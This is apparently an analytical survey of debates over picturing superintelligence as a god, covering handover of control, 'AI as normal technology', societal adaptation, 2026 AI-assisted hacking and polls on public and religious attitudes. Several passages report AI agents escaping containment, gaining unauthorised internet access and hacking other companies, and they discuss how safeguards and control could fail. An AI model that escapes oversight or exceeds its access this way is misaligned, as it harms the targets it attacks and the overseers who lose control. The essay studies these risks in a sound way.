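Newport goes further and says the companies are trying to summon "an AI messiah" and that their people are "far too weird" to act reasonably, which would leave nothing to discuss with them. He also says superintelligence is many key innovations away, but doesn't name them in that essay. Lindsay reports that the investor Peter Thiel has named Yudkowsky as a candidate for the Antichrist, on the theory that fear of AI could lead to a global tyranny.

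Jensen Huang criticises the people who make alarming claims about AI more than their beliefs. Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, reports an interview in which Huang called it "ridiculous" to scare people with claims that AI threatens human existence or will eliminate half of entry-level jobs. He said such claims come from people like himself, who become chief executives, adopt a "God complex" and soon think they know everything. He did not discuss whether AI would be a god.

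He also had real arguments. He said that writing code is only one task in a software engineer's job and that people want far more code than exists, so cheaper programming could create work for engineers. He added that frightening students away from the profession could leave the country short of engineers. An economist could test these claims about demand. The remark about a God complex adds nothing to them, since it would apply equally to a chief executive who was sure that AI was harmless.

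*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) quotes Huang as saying in September 2026 that there is a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. He was probably speaking loosely, but under the usual rule for updating beliefs, no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero. The rule is to multiply the starting odds by the strength of the new evidence, and zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Someone who starts at one in a thousand, by contrast, should move to about 9% after finding evidence a hundred times likelier if the danger is real. Statisticians call the advice not to start at zero Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken.

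Huang also said other AI leaders must be spreading fear for "ulterior reasons". He has an obvious interest of his own, because Nvidia sells more chips when AI develops at full speed. Hong points out that fear of rogue AI could also help Nvidia by creating demand for security products. A week after the "0%" interview, Nvidia released a system for stopping AI agents that exceed their authority, and Huang said AI would achieve its potential only "if we solve AI safety".

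## What the godlike picture does to debate about control and adaptation

Picturing ASI as a god can change what people think is worth doing about AI, even if it never changes their forecasts. Nvidia's system for stopping AI agents that exceed their authority is worth buying only if somebody can stop them. Nobody could stop an all-powerful machine, and fixing software, keeping backups or asking for a few years to prepare would be just as pointless against one. Any of these measures might help if ASI turns out to be powerful but limited.

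### The choices left when control looks hopeless

If a machine will defeat every attempt to control it, people can refuse to build it, build it correctly the first time, or build it and submit to it, and each choice has defenders.

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue against building ASI. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, and they expect human extinction if researchers create ASI with anything like today's methods. Like Yudkowsky's chess argument, theirs requires only that ASI have a large advantage over people, not unlimited power. They add the example of Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best.

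Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, combines the other two choices. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes him as saying that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was fully aligned. Her doubt matters more the more powerful the AI is, because nobody could correct an all-powerful ruler whose goals turned out to be slightly wrong.

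Other people expect to submit, though they don't want to. An employee of a big AI company told Teslo that he did not prefer this outcome but could see no other once superintelligence existed, and that it was better than everybody dying. Teslo describes the outcome as rule by an "AI God". People in San Francisco call the idea of entrusting humanity's future to AI "handoverism".

Zvi Mowshowitz dislikes handover but agrees that there are few choices. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the only plan he knows of that is less doomed than handover is not to build superintelligent AI. He considers a proposal from Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, who thinks people could keep control if AI improved slowly enough. Mowshowitz notes that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce such a speed limit.

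O'Sullivan objects that talk of an inevitable, God-like AI presents its builders as the only people who can protect everyone else from it. That fairly describes some companies' publicity. But Bensinger and colleagues see AI's power similarly and conclude that governments should stop the builders, so this picture of AI doesn't always favour the industry.

Adding safeguards reduces the risk from an AI only if the AI has limits. Suppose an AI has to get past five separate safeguards to cause a disaster, and each stops half the attempts that reach it. On average, one attempt in 32 will get past all five, and each extra safeguard would halve that risk. An all-powerful AI would get past every safeguard, however many were added.

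Limits don't guarantee safety, though. After 100 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is about 96%, so people also have to notice the attempts and repair the damage. A clever AI might also find one trick that defeats all the safeguards together, which would make the calculation far too optimistic. To judge whether partial measures are worthwhile, people have to estimate how big AI's advantage is instead of calling it infinite.

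People can also oppose building ASI without believing in it. Newport calls superintelligence a fairy tale, but he wants intervention against the leading companies because he thinks their commitment to it makes them incapable of reform.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) set out the best-known alternative to the godlike picture in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they aren't predicting that AI will matter little. They object to treating AI as a separate species that decides its own future, and argue that people can and should control it as a tool. They mean "normal technology" as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation.

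Narayanan and Kapoor begin with how a technology reaches the people it affects. Invention produces a new method, innovation turns the method into products, and diffusion spreads the products through society. In slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan illustrates this with programming. The invention is the large language model, and the innovation is a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion starts when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and continues as people adapt to what is now possible, for example with highly personalised software. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last ones are usually the slowest. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, however fast invention goes.

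They complain that "slippery concepts" such as superintelligence have clouded people's reasoning, a passage the former IBM executive Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes. They divide intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A mediocre official with the authority to sign permits has more power than a superb chess program, which has none. On this view an AI can become much more capable without becoming more powerful, as long as people don't give it money, authority or control of equipment.

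The most useful limits on AI therefore lie outside it. In their later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that many limits on an AI's power are, and should be, external, so that it can't overcome them by improving its own design. Their clearest example is medicine, where doctors answer to malpractice law and professional codes, regulators control medical devices, and a more capable model doesn't automatically get a licence to practise.

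They favor resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm it can't foresee. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI proved to be normal. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* describes how demanding such measures can be. Nuclear nonproliferation has required an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium.

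Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual concept of superintelligence as incoherent. They think there are few real-world mental tasks in which human limitations leave AI much room to pull ahead, as it did in chess. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions are testable, though they give no date for either. AI's proofs of 2026 suggest that mathematics, at least, is another task in which AI has much room to pull ahead.

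### Objections and answers

Some critics object to the word "normal". A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argues in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* that it is the wrong word if AI will be able to replace people in much of what they do within a few decades. Narayanan and Kapoor more or less concede this, saying that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world but wouldn't have conveyed what they were arguing against.

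A more serious objection is that AI may speed up its own adoption. Unlike a steam engine, an AI can write the software that connects it to a company's records and then train the staff. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people who see very fast adoption confuse deployment, which gives people access to a technology, with diffusion, which depends on how much they use it and what for. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but these were mostly curious early adopters, and a year later it had apparently reached only 200 million.

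They report that almost a year after ChatGPT began to offer "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. They also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. A change to the software had quickly removed much of what had looked like a slow human barrier, users' habits. They would call this innovation, since a company improved a product, but it is also an example of AI making its own adoption easier.

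Software can't easily remove every barrier. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. An AI could design a replacement, but someone would have to approve and pay for it, and thousands of controllers would have to change how they work.

Another objection is that an AI needn't be godlike to overpower the institutions meant to restrain it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The distinction between capability and power supports the objection better than this argument about motives, because an AI could also have great power without great capability. A general can seize a country without being cleverer than its citizens if the army obeys him. An AI that ran an army's communications or a country's payments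 might likewise be dangerous with quite ordinary abilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that nobody has to give an AI such a position. But external limits protect people only while somebody has a reason to maintain them, and competition may push people to give them up. If one bank approves loans in seconds with AI, its rivals will find it expensive to keep human loan officers. Machines could then end up controlling credit without any single bank deciding that they should.

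The objection that events have strengthened most is that AI companies can put a new model to work on their own research as soon as training ends, without persuading a customer or waiting for a regulator. Slow adoption in hospitals and courts would not delay this. If AI research then sped up enough, the rest of society might face a far stronger system before it had adjusted to the last one.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design can't overcome the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI. Scarce chips and slow experiments partly support this argument. But they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

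Their guide also says that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The events of 2026 make this hard to maintain. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year since the book of that name, reports that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. Nobody had released those agents to customers. Narayanan and Kapoor could count internal use as deployment, but then deployment can begin before anyone outside the company knows that the system exists.

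The same incidents count against their claim that controlling AI without first aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard. The incidents also count against the godlike picture, since people discovered what the agents had done and no catastrophe followed.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer one prediction that will soon be easy to check. When the *AI 2027* forecasters asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they replied that it would look pretty much as it did in 2025. They say that neither a disappointing model nor a sudden breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view, because it concerns AI's effects rather than its abilities. If their view is wrong, they expect all of it to be wrong.

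### How a society adapts

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. It defines resilience as a society's capacity to do this by identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked.

They trace harm from AI through five steps. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, this causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Companies and governments can intervene in the first two steps by changing what AI can do or who can get it. Adaptation means intervening in the other three. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms maker's staff into revealing passwords. The company can avoid some attacks by making staff names and addresses harder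 to find. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise the emails and by letting very few people see its most sensitive files. It can limit the damage from a successful theft by keeping misleading documents among the real ones.

Bernardi and colleagues apply the scheme to three larger dangers. They offer the measures as illustrations and don't claim that each would work.

| Danger | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
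|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made fakes in elections | Make interference a crime; check that social media accounts belong to people | Teach voters about fakes; record where genuine footage came from | Investigate openly; rerun the vote in extreme cases |
| Cyberattacks on vital services | Cooperate across borders to catch attackers; detect intruders early | Use AI to find and fix weaknesses; share warnings | Give hospitals backup power; practise restarting the grid |
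| AI taking over important decisions | Restrict automation until systems have proved trustworthy | Require human oversight and audits; protect whistleblowers | Remove harmful AI decision-makers; share reports of failures |

The remedies in the bottom row are the weakest because people can remove an AI from a position of authority only if they still have enough authority to do so. After an attack on a city's grid, by contrast, engineers can restart it because they still control it. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control could be an existential catastrophe, which nobody can repair afterwards. Adaptation is therefore most useful when harm comes in increments that society can survive.

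One argument for adaptation is that restricting access to AI models gets harder over time. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A government that wanted to restrict every model as capable as GPT-3 would have to supervise more and more companies, and perhaps one day individuals.

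Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, bases a strategy on this fall in cost. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguishes reaching the frontier, which gets more expensive each year, from reaching any fixed level of ability, which gets cheaper. Export controls on chips may slow progress at the frontier, but they can't permanently keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, from everyone who might misuse it. She compares the task to controlling nuclear weapons if a bomb needed less uranium every year, until the traces in a large plot of land were enough.

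Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by helping power companies improve their security or stockpiling protective equipment against an engineered disease. They can lengthen the buffer by holding back the release of powerful models or forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

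If an ability costs $100 million to create and the cost falls tenfold every two years, as GPT-3's did, attackers with $1 million would have to wait about four years to create it. But they don't have to create it themselves if somebody publishes a comparable model. The best Chinese models, many of them free to download, may be only about four months behind the best American ones. Defenders could fix a program in that time, but they couldn't replace the equipment in a country's power stations.

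Toner doesn't promise that her strategy will work. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". She limits her argument to people who misuse AI. She is much less confident that adaptation would protect anyone from an AI trying to take over, because people have long experience with dangerous tools but have never dealt with machines cleverer than themselves.

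### Adaptation in 2026

AI-assisted hacking is the first large test of these ideas. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

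This is strong evidence against treating AI attackers as unstoppable. It is less reassuring about adaptation, because most good security practice is old and the victims weren't following it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), one hacker used AI agents in October to breach more than a hundred company websites. The slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe hurts defenders here, because an attack can spread as soon as a few criminals adopt a tool, while the defence requires thousands of organisations to change their habits. The agency could also judge only the attacks it had seen, and it may have missed the cleverest.

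When an AI model found a weakness in HAWK, people adapted in a day. HAWK was a method of signing digital documents, designed to resist quantum computers, and a candidate to become a US standard. It had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so halving the strength of a 128-bit key would cut the work of an attack from about 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

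Conditions were close to ideal because the finders published the weakness instead of using it, a small group could withdraw the design, and nobody had deployed it, so nothing had to be replaced. Systems in use are much harder to change. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* that in early December American security agencies and eight large companies called for a rapid move to cryptography that can resist quantum computers. That move requires updating software and equipment across the world, which no committee can do quickly.

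Companies have also tried to use the buffer deliberately. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April, as an attempt to prevent a cybersecurity crisis after the company found that Mythos could hack as well as a national government. The "Black October" disclosures in Dean Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026) have a similar purpose. Frontier AI systems had found serious flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure, and the people who disclosed the flaws hoped to get them fixed before criminals exploited them. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, expects more such urgent projects to come and to overlap. If he is right, the number of buffers people can use at once will matter more than the length of each one.

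OpenAI's pause was a different kind of response. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). The cause lay in how OpenAI ran its own model, so better passwords at other companies would not have fixed it. OpenAI changed its development process and now runs frontier training without live internet access.

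OpenAI's pause poses a problem for both pictures of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say people needn't worry so much about how fast companies develop capabilities, but here the danger arose before release and the remedy was to stop development. Someone who expects control to fail completely has to explain why a company could halt the work, change its procedures and start again. The pause gives optimists only limited support, because containing this model doesn't show that anyone could contain a superintelligence, or that OpenAI's competitors would have stopped too.

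### Whether to hand over decisions

In November 2026, AI companies quarrelled publicly over whether humans should control superintelligence or submit to it. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also described an old company slide, disclosed in a court case, that summed up a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces the slide to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. The slide is poor evidence of company policy, but someone at Anthropic evidently thought the phrase was worth showing to colleagues.

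According to Mills, Amodei and others argue that once AI is plainly better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, insisting on human control would be unreasonable and perhaps immoral. They usually draw a comparison with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less if the figures show that such cars are safer.

The comparison leaves out what happens after a mistake. If self-driving cars start to crash, a regulator can take them off the road. If an AI has replaced the regulator, its mistakes may last until the AI itself corrects them. An AI could therefore be a bad choice of ruler even if it usually made better decisions than people, unless people kept the ability to remove it.

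Rival executives rejected handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and elsewhere called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Ball told Axios that the expectation of handover is extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, though not everyone there welcomes it. He calls it a silent consensus, and The Harvard Crimson quotes his explanation: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable."

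Amodei answered the Axios report on the day it appeared. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his post, which called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", and compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it made decisions faster. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talked about human control while building much the same products as everyone else. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him. Axios stood by its reporting, saying it "speaks for itself".

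Amodei mainly argued that Axios had confused an AI that governs society with one that completes a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Several of the remarks Mills cites fit the second description. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over", but he has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse. One of her examples, from *Machines of Loving Grace*, is harder to explain this way. In it, he imagined as one possible future an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. That is closer to governing society than to completing a task, although he was listing possibilities and suggested that the AI's judgements might derive from human values.

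Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz says it is consistent with every other public statement by Amodei that he has found. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and points to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post did not address his earlier remarks. Amodei has a commercial reason to sound reassuring, just as the rivals have one to make Anthropic sound sinister, so their published plans are a better guide than either side's motives.

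Governing may also be hard to separate from completing tasks. Deciding one loan application is a task, but an AI that decides every loan, job application and hospital admission in a country has much of the power of a government. People could lose control this way without believing that AI is a god or voting to obey it. Bernardi and colleagues described the process two years before the quarrel. Institutions adopt AI because it seems more efficient, its work becomes too complicated for people to check, and the institutions then rely on more AI to check it.

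Supporters of human control also used religious language. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, argued against giving machines authority by invoking the Book of Genesis, in which God gives humanity dominion over the Earth, and added "not to robots, not to agents".

Amodei says companies might have to slow down or stop in some circumstances, such as severe disruption to jobs or AI that helps build its successors without adequate human supervision. The second is already a practical question at his own company. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September and is speeding up work on the next model.

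## How the public responds to godlike and apocalyptic framings

Executives on both sides of the handover dispute said that people should stay in charge of AI, and most Americans agree. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that about eight in ten want the government to make human control of AI a priority. They may want this because they think AI will be almost all-powerful, because they think it is unreliable, or because they distrust the companies that make it. The poll didn't mention gods, so it can't show whether godlike language influenced the answers or whether religious people answered differently from everyone else.

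### What Americans think of superintelligence

Labow's figures come from AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. It interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026, from a panel recruited by random sampling. Such a panel is more likely to resemble the country than one of volunteers for online surveys. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that AI is developing too quickly (76% against 54%), but the two groups gave similar priority to human control.

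Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% of adults were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". That wording is easy to agree with, since someone who put the chance at one in a thousand might reasonably be somewhat concerned. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of people in another poll that month saw at least a moderate risk. In March 2025, only 37% had told YouGov they were concerned that AI could end the human race. Some of the difference may be a real rise in concern, because OpenAI's agents hacked other companies between the polls, but the pollsters also asked different questions.

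In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. The poll also found that 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop until somebody could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worry that AI will act on its own to harm people.

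Fewer polls ask about superintelligence itself, and those that do often come from groups with an interest in the answer. The main source for 2025 is the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute, which Max Tegmark co-founded, campaigns for limits on AI. It gave 2,000 adults short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI before asking what companies should do. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) argues from its own poll that voters want binding oversight. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports a survey by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm. The survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. It found that 61% of voters thought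 humans would keep little or no control over such AI.

The table compares these polls with a long-running question about AI in everyday life, from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Subject of the question | Poll | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased use of AI in daily life | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | More concerned than excited | 52% |
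| AI technology in the US | Labow for AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | It is developing too quickly | 64% |
| Future AI systems | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Concerned that they could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Expert-level AI | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | Never build it, or not until it is proven safe and controllable | 57% |
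| Superhuman AI | The same poll | The same adults | The same answer | 64% |
| AI smarter than humans | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Companies should not build it until they can demonstrate control | 82% |
| Superintelligent AI | Mousicos on Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Oppose companies building it | 58% |

Only the Future of Life Institute's two rows show how the same people answered nearly the same question about a more powerful machine. Opposition rose by seven points, a modest change given that superhuman AI would, by definition, surpass every expert. The other rows differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of what the AI is called. But they give no sign that the word "superintelligent" causes special alarm, since the poll that used it had the lowest figure for AI beyond human level.

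The choices a poll offers matter much more. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show control over it. A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe is nearly the same policy, but only 21% of voters chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban.

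These answers could be consistent. The standards in the question included measures to stop AI evading human control, so a voter could believe they would achieve everything a ban would. Some people also tend to agree with any reasonable statement a pollster reads to them, and a forced choice prevents this. The poll used volunteers from online panels, but the swing from 21% to 63% happened within one sample, so sample quality doesn't explain it.

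The public's expectations also differ from the scenario in *AI 2027*. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, about half of adults expected superhuman AI within five years, but few thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to it (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Many people therefore expect superhuman AI without expecting an intelligence explosion.

### Religious belief and attitudes to AI

*God or the Machine?* (2026) provides some evidence that religious people resist a machine that others compare to God. Its first study surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans and found that more religious people were more anxious about AI. The second surveyed 411 religious Americans about whether AI was a threat, and again linked stronger religiosity to more negative attitudes. It also measured three possible explanations for the link: progressive moral views, the belief that God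 created humans in his image, and an aversion to "playing God". The paper suggests that social identity and moral objections to interfering with nature both play a part.

An aversion to playing God is an objection to what the builders are doing, so someone can hold it and still think the machine is quite ordinary. Many opponents of genetically modified maize, for example, see the maize as ordinary too.

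Experiments by Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright suggest the opposite. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (2023), they prompted some participants to think about God, then offered all participants recommendations from an AI or a person. Those who had been thinking about God were more willing to consider the AI's advice on choices that included food, mutual funds and dental procedures. Karataş and Cutright argue that thoughts of God make people feel small and remind them that humans make mistakes, which weakens their preference for a human adviser.

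They also tested whether people accepted AI because it seemed as mysterious as God, and found no support for this. They argue that AI gained acceptance because people thought less of human advisers, which doesn't require anyone to see AI as divine. Other researchers have failed to replicate several well-known experiments in which a reminder of religion changed behaviour, so an independent team needs to repeat this result.

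For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues asked 695 Americans, in two surveys in March and September 2025, how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot. People who called themselves more religious did so more often (correlations of 0.21 and 0.27), and the link was stronger for those who prayed and attended services more (0.31 and 0.33). Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 11% of the variation between people.

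Religious people seem to ask AI for moral advice mainly because they seek moral advice more often in general. Zheng and colleagues also recorded how often participants sought it from 13 sources that were neither AI nor religious. Analysed on its own, this general habit statistically accounted for 81% of the link between religious practice and asking AI in the first survey, and 66% in the second. A belief that chatbots are trusted moral authorities accounted for a smaller part. Neither seeing chatbots as human-like nor deferring to authority explained any more of the link once the researchers had controlled for the other factors.

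The link was also stronger among people who had easy access to other sources of advice, so people don't appear to be using chatbots as substitutes for a missing priest or friend. A churchgoer who consults a chatbot about a family quarrel has probably asked her sister too, so she isn't treating it as an oracle. However, some people choose high numbers on every scale in a questionnaire, and this alone would make asking AI and asking others appear related. The surveys also measured everything at the same time, so they can't show what causes what.

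Kozak and Fel (2024), in *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, surveyed 2,098 students in Poland and the UK about whether they would entrust AI with jobs such as medical care, legal work and looking after children. On a scale from 6 to 30, students who did not practise a religion scored 11.7 for trust in AI, and those who practised regularly scored 14.2. Their review of earlier research includes one study in which religious people felt more anger or fear towards AI, and another in which more religious members of historically dominant Christian churches felt less anxious about it.

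These findings can all be true because they concern different things. Someone can worry about where AI is taking society, or even think building superintelligence is a sin, and still ask ChatGPT for advice. Karataş and Cutright compared AI with human advisers, and people can trust a machine slightly more than a person while trusting neither very much. They also changed what participants were thinking about for a few minutes, whereas the surveys compared people who differ in many ways besides religion. Finally, the samples came from different countries, where being religious may go with different politics, ages and levels of education.

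None of these studies measured whether participants thought AI was like a god, so they can't show whether religious people are more or less likely to worship it.

### What churches say

Religious leaders who have discussed the comparison between AI and God have mostly condemned it. Zheng and colleagues report that the Vatican cautioned in 2025 against putting artefacts in God's place, and that Pope Leo XIV warned in 2026 against relying on AI as an oracle. Catholics have also objected to AI in a religious role. Catholic.com launched an AI "priest" in 2024 and removed its clerical title within two days because of the public reaction.

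*AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026), an October article in The Wall Street Journal, describes a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina. Hutchinson began with the Book of Revelation, explained how AI would fit into the end times, and told his congregation, "AI wants to be God." The Pope's warning against treating a chatbot as an oracle concerns a mistake by the user, which is worse if the chatbot is unreliable. Hutchinson, by contrast, credits AI with an ambition of its own, which many sceptics would not.

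Hutchinson said he was answering questions from his congregation of about 150. In roughly 50 years of preaching, he said, he had never heard as much anxiety about anything, including wars and the economy, as he now hears about AI. The more people predict doom, he added, the more his listeners conclude that "the preacher must have been right". Robert Geraci traced how an old Christian story reached technologists, and in Orangeburg technologists' warnings are in turn making that story more believable.

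One pastor can't show what American churches think, especially one who drew a reporter's attention with an unusual sermon. But Higgins sees a wider political risk for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because people can readily organise through churches. A congregation could campaign against a data centre even if its members disagreed about whether AI appears in the Book of Revelation.

### Whether frightening stories change minds

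Critics of apocalyptic talk often say that it distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and fake images. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, except for a control group, which read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing style consistent.

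Stories about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. There was also a rise of 0.31 on a ten-point scale in the third experiment, but it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

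Most of the results count against the distraction theory, but one supports it. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference that just missed significance after the correction. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for that result, so a large distraction effect is unlikely, though a small one is possible.

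Five headlines are also a weak substitute for years of news coverage. And people can worry about two dangers at once more easily than a parliamentary committee can investigate both at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the similar point that the experiments leave open whether existential risk draws funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms.

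A story can change what people believe without moving them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who say warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had little reason to want this result.

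They offer three explanations for it: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. A title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may therefore attract attention and then put people off. These explanations come from general psychology, and ranking the messages doesn't show which explanation is right. People may simply think losing a job is more likely than extinction.

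The book's argument may be more persuasive to people who stay to hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk about the book in March 2026. Newcomers to the subject raised their estimates of the risk, while people who already knew it well did not. Everyone there had chosen to attend, so the talk might have had much less effect on the general public, and the survey had no comparison group.

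An actual incident seems to persuade people who aren't convinced by warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which participants turned a dial to rate a message as they listened. In July, the message cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked targets including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engagious reports that the July groups had treated the danger as conjecture, but in August it seemed real to both liberals and conservatives.

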